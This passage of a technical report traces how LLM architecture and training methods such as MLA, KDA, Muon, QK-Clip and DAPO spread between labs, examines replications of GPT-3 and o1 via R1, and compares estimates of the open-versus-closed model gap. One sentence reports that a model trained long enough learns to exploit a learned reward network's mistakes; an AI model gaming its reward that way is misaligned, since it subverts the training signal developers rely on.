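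Other developers had the same options and chose differently. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 4 use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* calls it the easiest of the memory-saving designs to engineer. Alibaba also left the shared expert out of Qwen3, although its previous MoE models had one, and didn't explain why in its report. Anyone deciding whether to include one would have to repeat whatever tests Alibaba ran.

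### Linear attention: from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi K3

MLA shrinks the record of past tokens, but the record still grows with the text. Linear attention replaces it with a memory of fixed size, a matrix $S$ that the model updates at every token. In Gated DeltaNet, the update has two steps:

$$\tilde S = \alpha_t S_{t-1}, \qquad S_t = \tilde S - \beta_t\,(\tilde S k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

The forget gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, first fades everything in the memory. The memory then returns $\tilde S k_t$ for the current key. The bracketed term is the error between this output and the correct value $v_t$, and $\beta_t$ sets how much of that error to remove. If the key has length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, the updated memory returns exactly $v_t$ for that key. KDA replaces the single number $\alpha_t$ with a separate one for each channel, so the memory can keep some kinds of information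 longer than others, as SemiAnalysis explains. In Kimi K3, each head's memory is a 128-by-128 matrix regardless of the text's length, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

A fixed-size memory can't retain every detail of a long text, so developers build hybrids, such as Moonshot's pattern of three KDA layers followed by one MLA layer.

In the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert traces how the idea in Gated DeltaNet spread to Ai2's Olmo Hybrid, Alibaba's Qwen models and Moonshot's Kimi Linear and K3. Lambert considers this spread quick, although about nineteen months separate the Gated DeltaNet paper from K3. Alibaba used the idea in Qwen before Moonshot released K3, and Raschka's review of open-weight models from January and February 2026 already describes Qwen3.5 as a continuation of hybrid attention.

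Moonshot introduced KDA in October 2025 with Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model, and published the kernel with it. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describe K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of that model, at 58 times the size. Moonshot also changed the method, for example by setting a lower bound on how fast the memory can decay. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, this keeps intermediate values in a range that the fastest parts of a graphics processor can handle.

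The first large model with KDA from another developer was GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). *GLM 5.3 Flash* (2026), a page by the hosting company Featherless, dates the model's publication to 25 August. The model has 320 billion parameters. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* list 34 KDA layers and 11 layers that combine MLA with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which each token attends only to selected earlier tokens.

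Z.ai took ten months to get from the KDA paper to a large model, and Moonshot, which had invented the method, took nine. Most of the lag therefore seems to be development time that any team would need, with very little due to the time information takes to spread. The comparison is rough because Moonshot's K3 is almost nine times as large as Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, and Moonshot must have worked on KDA before publishing it.

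MiniMax moved in the opposite direction, from a similar linear hybrid in M1 back to plain grouped-query attention in the later M2.5. A table of first adoptions leaves out reversals like this.

### Why it takes so long: the case of Muon

Muon's history is well enough documented to show what fills the months between publication and a large model.

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, whereas AdamW, the optimiser most developers had long used, adjusts each weight separately. Muon first decomposes the momentum $M$, a running average of recent gradients, as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. The matrices $U$ and $V$ hold the directions in which the weights would move, and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each. A few strong directions usually dominate, so Muon replaces $M$ with $O = UV^\top$, which gives every direction the same strength and can be approximated with a few matrix multiplications. Jordan's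 *Muon optimizer* repository reports a gain of over 30 percent in sample efficiency, with less than 3 percent more running time.

Early evidence for Muon came from a public contest to train a tiny language model as fast as possible. In October 2024, switching from AdamW to Muon improved the record by 35 percent. By the end of the year, Jordan's group had used Muon on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but did not know whether it would work for models above 20 billion parameters or training runs of more than a trillion tokens.

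Developers had good reason to wait for an answer. Many optimisers have beaten AdamW in a paper but never been widely adopted, often because the paper compared them with a badly tuned AdamW. In a 2025 evaluation described in the study notes *Muon*, Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow.

In February 2025, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. After fixing two problems, they trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

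One problem was that the weights kept growing. *AdaMuon* (2025) explains that they could become too large for the 16-bit number format to represent precisely. Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

The other problem was that the size of Muon's updates depends on the shape of the matrix. If $O$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the squares of its entries add up to $\min(m,n)$, so a typical entry has size

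$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(m,n)}{mn}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\max(m,n)}}.$$

Large matrices therefore receive smaller changes per weight. Moonshot multiplied by $\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ to cancel this effect and by 0.2 to match the typical size of an AdamW update. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the rule became

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\big(0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}\;O_t + \lambda W_t\big).$$

A team switching from AdamW to the Muon optimizer could now keep the learning rate it had already tuned. Liu and colleagues concluded that Muon worked "out-of-the-box on large-scale training".

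**A failure that appears only at large scale.** That conclusion held for five months, until Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter test model with Muon and the largest attention scores soon passed 1,000. Training often becomes unstable at that level, and sometimes fails. These scores, or logits, are the scaled products $q \cdot k / \sqrt{d}$ of queries and keys, and attention weights depend on them exponentially. A token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight.

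Neither of the two standard remedies for exploding attention scores was good enough. Capping the scores doesn't stop the queries and keys from growing. Normalising the queries and keys would work with ordinary attention, but not with MLA, which never builds the full keys when the model is running. Moonshot had combined MLA with an optimiser that makes exploding scores more common, and neither Jordan's nor DeepSeek's publications covered the two together.

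Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each update, it checks the largest score $S^h_{\max}$ that each head $h$ produced. If that exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the method computes

$$\gamma_h = \frac{\tau}{S^h_{\max}}$$

and multiplies that head's query weights and key weights by $\sqrt{\gamma_h}$ each. For a head with a largest score of 400 and a threshold of 100, $\gamma_h$ is 0.25. Both sets of weights are halved, which brings the score for the same input back to 100. Only a few heads ever explode, so Moonshot clips them individually and leaves the rest alone.

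MLA needs one more adjustment because all heads share its position-carrying key, and shrinking that key to limit one head's scores would also affect the other heads. Moonshot leaves the key unchanged and instead multiplies the matching part of the query by the full $\gamma_h$, so both parts of the score still shrink by the same factor.

With $\tau = 100$, Kimi K2's largest scores hit the limit early in training and settled into a lower range after about 30 percent of the run. Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the loss. Its report gives the complete optimiser in 18 lines of pseudo-code, so another team could add QK-Clip in an afternoon. Moonshot had to train a model three times the size of Moonlight to learn that it needed the method.

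Some failures appear even later. K3 has no explicit encoding of token positions. Alibaba's Qwen team tried the same simplification and saw no difference during pretraining, but after post-training its model often failed to stop generating text.

**A model's architecture is hard to change midway through training.** The type of attention and the numbers of heads and experts determine the shapes of the weight matrices, so a developer that reads about a better design halfway through pretraining usually has to finish the run with the old one or start again. The model then goes through post-training and testing before release. Even a perfect report can therefore come too late for one generation of models and first affect the next.

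Developers can sometimes replace part of a model's architecture later. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 100 days after K3's weights. Raschka found that it keeps all the KDA layers but uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention in the layers that previously used MLA. In those layers, each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions. The short gap between releases suggests that Moonshot adapted the existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

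### Which way the techniques travelled

Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's designs, and DeepSeek later drew on Moonshot's work on Muon. *MeqMuon* (2026) lists the update-size setting as 0.2 in Moonshot's Moonlight and Kimi K2 and 0.18 in DeepSeek-V4. Z.ai has used techniques from both companies. PyTorch lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models that Z.ai pretrained with Muon, and GLM-5 also uses DeepSeek's sparse attention. GLM-5.3-Flash adds Moonshot's KDA and another DeepSeek technique, which widens the path that carries information between layers.

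The evidence that Chinese reports shaped American models is weaker. Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia developed, and Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron hybrids closer to Mamba, an older design in the same family. Neither need have drawn on a Chinese report. Training methods provide better examples. Nvidia's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra mentions the masking rule for RL that first appeared with the Chinese model Ring-1T. PyTorch, the most common deep-learning library, offers Moonshot's version of Muon as an option, and its documentation cites Moonshot's paper as the source.

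Ideas also flowed from the United States to China. Moonshot's KDA extends Gated DeltaNet, and Moonshot may also have borrowed from Nemotron for K3. K3 compresses each token's representation from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts. Raschka considers this essentially the same design as Nemotron 3 Ultra's.

Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can tell whether their flagship models use any of the five techniques, because the companies publish neither the weights nor the recipes for those models. The lag from open reports to closed developers is therefore unknown. Lambert writes that Moonshot is solving many of the same problems as people at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the closed developers could have copied a solution, found their own or had one years earlier. OpenAI did release the weights of gpt-oss, but they don't show which optimiser produced them, and the flagship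 models may have a different design.

### Whether the reports were the route

A matching design doesn't prove that one team learned it from another's report. The evidence that Kimi K2 drew on DeepSeek-V3's report is strong because Moonshot cites the report, lists the differences between the two designs and explains why it used more experts and fewer attention heads. It is less clear that DeepSeek-V4's use of Muon draws on Moonshot's paper. The factor $\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ follows from two lines of algebra, and any team that wanted to match AdamW's updates would probably end up with a multiplier near 0.2. DeepSeek could have worked out the same rule independently, though it had more than ten months to read Moonshot's paper.

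A report can come out too late to have influenced a model released after it. GLM-5.3-Flash appeared only 29 days after the K3 report, so Z.ai almost certainly learned about KDA from the Kimi Linear release the previous October instead. Learning it from the K3 report would have left Z.ai less than a month to choose the architecture, pretrain the model on a new 30-trillion-token corpus, post-train it and test it anonymously with the public. The 29-day gap is therefore poor evidence for the within-weeks claim. Z.ai's page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, mentions only "linear attention" and doesn't credit Moonshot. The name KDA appears in outside descriptions such as vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash*, a guide to running the model. Nvidia's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra is an unlikely source for K3 for the same reason, since it came out in June 2026, only weeks before K3.

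Developers working on the same bottlenecks could also plausibly discover the same technique independently. In 2026 Moonshot replaced the standard connections between layers with Attention Residuals, and DeepSeek replaced them with its wider path. If they had happened to choose the same solution, it would have looked like copying.

Developers can also learn about an architecture from released weights, and a competent team could have worked out MLA from the weights and the code that runs them. Muon is better evidence for the value of publication because an optimiser is not part of the finished model. Other developers could learn about Moonshot's two fixes and QK-Clip only from Moonshot's papers and code or from people who had worked on these techniques. Engineers who change employers rarely leave a public record of what they passed on, so these traces can't separate their contribution from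 that of the papers.

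## Replication attempts: what others could rebuild, and what the reports left out

Replication attempts are better evidence than matching designs of what a report leaves out, because teams that openly try to rebuild a published model can compare their results with the original and describe what they had to work out for themselves. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights or the training code. It released o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training recipe. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with weights and a report. Other developers caught up with o1 much faster than with GPT-3, although OpenAI had disclosed less about o1, so something other than disclosure must explain much of the lag.

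### GPT-3 and the two-year wait for OPT-175B

GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, showed how much a model could gain from size. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, traces what other developers did next. Cottier calls a model GPT-3-like if it predicts text, uses all its parameters for every token and took at least $10^{23}$ operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months but waited another year to publish. Eight more GPT-3-like models followed before May 2022, and the public could not download any of the nine.

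None of these developers seems to have been trying to copy GPT-3. Cottier counts a model as a replication if it has the same architecture, was trained from scratch and scores within 2 percent of the original on benchmarks. Meta's OPT-175B, which came 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, was the first explicit attempt to meet this standard successfully. It only just qualified, since its accuracy was about 2 percent lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks. Cottier later added that OPT-175B was very likely a significantly worse model overall, so by a stricter standard nobody had replicated GPT-3 by then.

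Once Meta began, the project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and the paper came out about four months after training ended. About sixteen months of the lag therefore passed before Meta started. By then, Nvidia had released the A100 chip, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100 chips OpenAI had used. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost Meta $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for OpenAI, and that Meta needed a core team of 11 people instead of 25.

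The tools had improved too. A model as large as GPT-3 doesn't fit on one processor, so the training software has to divide it among many and keep them all busy. OpenAI neither released nor explained the software it used for this, so other developers got an important part of the GPT-3 recipe from Nvidia. Nvidia researchers had released an open-source program called Megatron-LM in 2019 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and they extended it to much larger models in 2021. Meta used Megatron-LM code for OPT-175B, and other developers used it for several other large models.

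EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but stopped at GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters that used about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the compute for free. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, first told Cottier that the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more processors, but later put the chance at 40 to 50 percent.

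According to Cottier, compute was the main obstacle across the cases, followed by engineering skill. Training data and research ideas mattered much less, because data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas became public. Compute and skill can partly replace each other. Cottier thinks only the top three to seven labs had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3 on a total compute budget of about $2 million. With about $10 million, a team could afford more failed runs, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. By this estimate, a top lab's know-how and better hardware access were worth roughly $8 million in compute, although both budget figures are uncertain by a factor of three or more.

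Google and DeepMind already had the money, processors and engineers, but Cottier thinks they had not realized how useful models like GPT-3 would be or how predictable the gains from scaling up were. Cottier's best guess is that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up their work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that the company had started scaling up before GPT-3 appeared but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

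Cottier could not separate the effect of the GPT-3 paper from the effects of publicity and inside information. Publicity may have mattered, since public excitement about GPT-3 rose sharply when people began posting what they had done with it through OpenAI's API, not when the paper came out. Those posts contained no training details.

### From o1 to R1 without a recipe

OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained this behaviour with RL and published test results, but it did not publish the algorithm, data or settings. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later.

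The usual benchmark for these models was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number, which makes marking easy. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that R1 scored 79.8 percent and the December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2 percent. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, without first training it to imitate worked examples. Its original score of 71.0 percent was comparable to that of the September version of o1, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

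DeepSeek therefore matched the first o1 after four months and the December version after about five weeks. Five weeks is too short to study the December model and build a response, so DeepSeek must have been well into its own work by the time that model came out.

DeepSeek also had most of what it needed. It had published GRPO seven months before o1 appeared, and it had finished a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, by December 2024. The remaining training was short, with final runs on 512 Nvidia H800 chips of about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 more for R1. DeepSeek puts the cost, including generating training examples, at $294,000, based on a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the base model and earlier experiments on a smaller one. Even so, a lab that already had a good base model could attempt something like o1 for a small fraction of the $12 million that GPT-3's training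 run had cost, and could try many times in four months.

Moonshot published its own report on large-scale RL in the same month as DeepSeek, and in March 2025 *DAPO* listed reasoning models from Google, Alibaba and xAI as well. All these developers built their models without OpenAI's recipe. They may have benefited from knowing that o1 worked, but some were already experimenting with RL and might have succeeded anyway.

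DeepSeek writes that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, so its base model may have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly. It says it did not deliberately add such data in the final phase of pretraining. If the base model learned much this way, some of R1's ability came from a kind of accidental distillation.

### What followed the R1 report

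DeepSeek published much more about R1 than OpenAI had about o1. Its report named the algorithm and described the simple rules that set the rewards. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. DeepSeek said it avoided using a second neural network to score the reasoning because a model trained for long enough learns to exploit that network's mistakes. It also released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and several smaller models trained on R1's outputs.

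About a week later, Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, the launch post for an effort to rebuild the whole pipeline in public, said that DeepSeek had not explained how it collected its reasoning data. DeepSeek had also released no training code, so outsiders did not know which settings worked best or how they should change with model size. Yet the same post claimed that making a powerful reasoning model was now very simple for anyone with a capable base model and good data.

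Small replications appeared within days or weeks and seemed to support that claim. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys many of them. TinyZero applied the method to a base model with 3 billion parameters. SimpleRL-Zero used a 7-billion-parameter maths model and only 8,000 training problems, and reached 36.7 percent on AIME 2024. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) mentions a tutorial on reproducing R1-Zero's behaviour, written by the Chinese learning community Datawhale.

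Open-R1 was more ambitious and went more slowly. Hugging Face collected 220,000 maths problems and had R1 write two to four solutions to each. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these solutions scored 36.7 percent on AIME 2024 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, while DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size scored 55.5. When Ecosyste.ms, a software index, recorded the project in April 2026, the latest code was about seven months old and the description still read "work in progress". The lack of updates may reflect fading interest in R1 more than difficulty, since better open-weight models had come out by then.

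### DAPO and the missing 17 points

ByteDance and its partners published DAPO, the paper that introduced clip-higher, on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after R1's release. Their target was the 47 percent that DeepSeek reported on AIME 2024 after applying R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba. The DAPO team started from the same base model, so any difference in score had to come from the training or the test conditions.

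The *DAPO* team trained its model on 17,000 maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Software often fails to recognise a correct answer written in an unexpected form, so the team rewrote the problems to have whole-number answers. If the original answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$, for example, the team gave its form as $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asked for $k + m + n$, which is 19. In each round of training, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 512 problems, and the team then updated it 16 times on those 8,192 responses. For the final test, the model attempted every AIME problem 32 times and the team averaged the results.

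With plain GRPO, the model scored only 30 percent, 17 points below DeepSeek's. Other groups had run into similar trouble, and the team suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of its report. It looked for the problems itself and added five changes, one after another:

| Training method | Problem the change addresses | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | Responses cut off at the length limit count as wrong even if the reasoning is sound | 36 |
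| + clip-higher | The model's answers become nearly identical | 38 |
| + soft overlong punishment | The model gets no warning as it nears the length limit | 41 |
| + token-level loss | Each token in a long response counts for less | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | The model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves | 50 |

Two of the changes deal with length. Overlong filtering leaves cut-off responses out of the update altogether. Soft overlong punishment adds a penalty that grows with the length of the response. With a limit of 20,480 tokens and a warning zone covering the last 4,096, the extra reward for a response of length $n$ is

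$$R_{\text{length}}(n) = \begin{cases} 0 & n \le 16{,}384 \\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384 - n}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < n \le 20{,}480 \\[4pt] -1 & n > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

A correct response of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the warning zone, earns 0.5 instead of 1.

The DAPO team used a token-level loss, which averages over all tokens in a group of responses at once and gives each the same weight. GRPO averages over the tokens in each response first and then over the responses, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the influence of one in a 1,000-token response. That makes it hard for the model to learn from good long reasoning, and hard to discourage the repetition and gibberish that very long responses often contain. Switching to token-level loss raised the score by only one point, but it made training more stable.

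Dynamic sampling added the most. If all 16 responses to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. This happens more often as the model improves. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that all 16 responses get the same result is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}.$$

For $p = 0.95$ this is about 44 percent, and for $p = 0.99$ about 85 percent. The DAPO team discarded such problems and kept sampling until useful ones filled the batch. Generating the extra responses took time, but the model reached the same score in fewer steps and less time overall.

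These gains depend on the order in which the team added the changes, so dynamic sampling would not necessarily add eight points to plain GRPO. The final score of 50 also isn't clearly better than DeepSeek's 47, because the difference is smaller than the 3.3 points that one AIME problem is worth. The original gap of 17 points is about five problems, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the comparison still involves only one reported score from each team.

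DeepSeek later published many of the missing settings in the January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1*, which lists learning rates, batch sizes, response lengths and the number of training problems of each type. In the first RL stage of R1, DeepSeek set the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ to 10, far above the usual 0.2 or the 0.28 of clip-higher. A token with a probability of 0.01 could rise to 0.11, compared with 0.0128 under clip-higher. The lower limit, $1 - \varepsilon$, becomes −9, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative.

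DeepSeek now writes that the clipping limit "plays a crucial role in training" and that a low value can block learning from a significant number of tokens. Its list of contributions credits Zhibin Gou with proposing the large limit, so at least one person at DeepSeek knew about a problem that outside teams then had to discover for themselves. The limit may not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek doesn't list a clipping limit for the 32-billion-parameter run, and that run also allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, well above the DAPO team's limit. A test of plain GRPO on this base model with all of DeepSeek's settings would show how much those settings contributed, but nobody has published one.

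Hugging Face's description, "very simple", was too optimistic. The DAPO team had a capable base model, good data, plenty of compute and a mature training framework, but its first serious run scored 30, well short of DeepSeek's published 47. Without that target, the team might have accepted 30 as the best RL could do with a model of this size.

### Small demonstrations and full-scale matches

A small replication can show that a method works in principle without showing that the team could build the original model. R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the DAPO model. The scores in Zhang and colleagues' survey come from models of very different sizes, and many of the developers also had help from R1 itself:

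| Model | Parameters | Help from R1 | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | | 79.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 7 billion | none | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | none | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 32 billion | none | 48.1 |
| DAPO | 32 billion | none | 50.0 |
| VAPO | 32 billion | none | 60.4 |
| Light-R1 | 32 billion | R1 wrote the solutions it learned from | 73.0 |
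| Skywork-OR1-Preview | 32 billion | started from DeepSeek's distilled model | 79.7 |

For anyone who wanted a good small reasoning model, R1's weights were more useful than its report. Skywork-OR1 comes within 0.1 points of R1 at a twentieth of the size, but its developers started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs and that scored 72.6 at the start. Light-R1 narrowly beat that distilled model by training on R1's solutions. Other teams did surprisingly well with very little data. One trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 R1 solutions and reached 56.7 percent, higher than DAPO.

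The models trained without using R1 are a better test of the report, but the largest has only 32 billion parameters. As with Muon, some problems appear only in larger models. DeepSeek had to copy its busiest experts onto several processors to balance the load, and move parts of the system in and out of graphics memory between stages of training. A team working with Qwen2.5-32B doesn't face the load-balancing problem because that model has no experts. GRPO itself can also behave differently in mixture-of-experts models, where the Qwen team had trouble with it that led to GSPO.

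Long training runs can also produce results that short ones don't. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At step 8,200 it doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and response length and scores both jumped. A team that stopped earlier or kept a lower limit would have missed this.

Some large developers overtook R1 within a few months. By May 2025, Zhang and colleagues had listed ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 at 86.7 percent on AIME 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 85.7. These models matched R1 in ability, but neither company was trying to copy it. Both had their own base models, and Alibaba had previewed a reasoning model, QwQ, before R1 came out. DeepSeek's report may have saved them months of work or almost none.

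### What a recipe adds to knowing that something works

Suppose a developer would take time $T_0$ to reach a result with no news of anyone else's success, $T_1$ if it knew only that someone had succeeded, and $T_2$ if it also had the recipe. Then

$$\text{value of the news} = T_0 - T_1, \qquad \text{value of the recipe} = T_1 - T_2.$$

For any one developer and result, at most one of the three times happens. DeepSeek took four months after o1, roughly a $T_1$, and the DAPO team took eight weeks after R1, roughly a $T_2$. The difference of about two months isn't a reliable estimate of the recipe's value, because DeepSeek trained a 671-billion-parameter model to match the best in the world, while the DAPO team matched a much weaker 32-billion-parameter one. Nor did each team necessarily start on the day the model it was trying to match came out. Cottier's six months for GPT-3 is an estimate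 of $T_0 - T_1$, but it includes whatever Google and DeepMind learned from the paper, which is part of the recipe's value.

Comparing GPT-3 with o1 is weak evidence of how much publication speeds replication. DeepMind took seven months to train Gopher after GPT-3, while DeepSeek took four to match o1 with less information. But by 2024, more labs had the money and skill to compete, the hardware was far better, and adding RL to an existing base model cost much less than pretraining a new one. Any of these differences could hide a large benefit from publication.

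DeepSeek released the R1 report and weights together, and both received enormous publicity, so developers who then built reasoning models may have been responding to the report, the weights or the publicity. The public record is also incomplete. Teams that try to copy a model and fail often publish nothing, and those that succeed may keep the result private, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year.

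Zhang and colleagues compare the RL methods of 15 R1 replication projects. All of them reward the model for a correct final answer, as DeepSeek did, but only five use standard GRPO. The others use an older algorithm called PPO or their own variants, and several of these matched or beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run. Open-Reasoner-Zero did so with PPO and no reward for formatting. The exact algorithm therefore seems to have mattered less than starting with a good base model, training it for long enough on hard problems with checkable answers, and rewarding correct ones.

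The approach in the DeepSeek-R1 report can be described in a few sentences, but it gave developers much more than the news that o1 existed. They learned that they could skip the learned judge of reasoning steps and, in R1-Zero's case, the worked examples. A team that knew only that o1 worked would have had to test those options itself. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others had done so within a few months, so the published approach probably saved a strong lab weeks or months rather than years. A university group that could not afford many experiments might not have tried without it.

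The details took longer to work out. The DAPO team reached 30 percent using the public method on the same base model. Although it was a well-funded industrial team, it needed until eight weeks after the release to find the remaining details. It then published its code, data and settings, and clip-higher was in shared training software a day later.

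## The measured gap between open and closed models, and what it says about know-how

News reports about how fast open-weight developers catch up usually quote the gap, in months, between the best open-weight and the best closed models on standard tests, and rarely mention code histories or replications. Recent estimates of the gap range from about two months to ten. Know-how is only one of the things that determine the gap, so these estimates are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that know-how spreads within weeks.

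### How researchers measure the gap

Raschka uses the simplest method, counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model with that score came out. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. By this count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Amazon's Ergo 175.

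The research group Epoch AI measured the gap using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight scores trailed the best closed scores by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's headline figure was three months.

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the gap again with a different calculation. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which that model could plausibly have matched the best closed model of the time. It re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted a match as plausible if the open-weight model beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average lag was four months.

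Another analysis from May 2026 covered 17 benchmarks. For each score level, usually in steps of five percentage points, it measured the time from when the first closed model crossed the level to when the first open-weight model did. The recent gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular period, so a single trend line is misleading. The paper divides language models into three eras, chooses tests for each, and measures how long open-weight developers took to match an early closed leader. In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI opened that model to developers. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, matching the leader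 took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. The drop from 8.5 months to 4.8 is close to a halving, but the drop from 8.5 to 6 is not, and three eras provide very few data points for a trend.

Measurements of hacking ability tend to show a longer gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models with a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March 2026 (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that some of these scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security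 Institute in July 2026, puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

| Measurement | What it compares | Where the count ends | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | Average since January 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | Daily average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| 17-benchmark analysis, May 2026 | Public tests | Release of the open-weight model | 4–6 months |
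| 17-benchmark analysis, May 2026 | Private tests | Release of the open-weight model | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Release of the open-weight model | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Agent tasks | Release of the open-weight model | 4.8–6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Date of the analysis | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Date of the analysis | 93 days |

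### Why the figures differ

Some of the variation comes from the choice of dates. The gap shrinks on the day a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by one day every day until the next one. Raschka's 93 days for 3 December is K3.1 Pro's 64 days plus the 29 days since its release. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot was selling access to the model from 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. Measuring to the start of paid access instead gives 52 days.

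Researchers also disagree about what counts as a match. Raschka counts DeepSeek-R1 as having matched a closed model, with a lag of 130 days from OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024. On the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025. Epoch AI's estimated lag of four months would become six if a match required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's.

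The measured gap probably depends most on which tests researchers use. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The model was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked for its own technical report. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them used non-public questions.

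CAISI combined its results with a method from educational testing. If model $i$ has ability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

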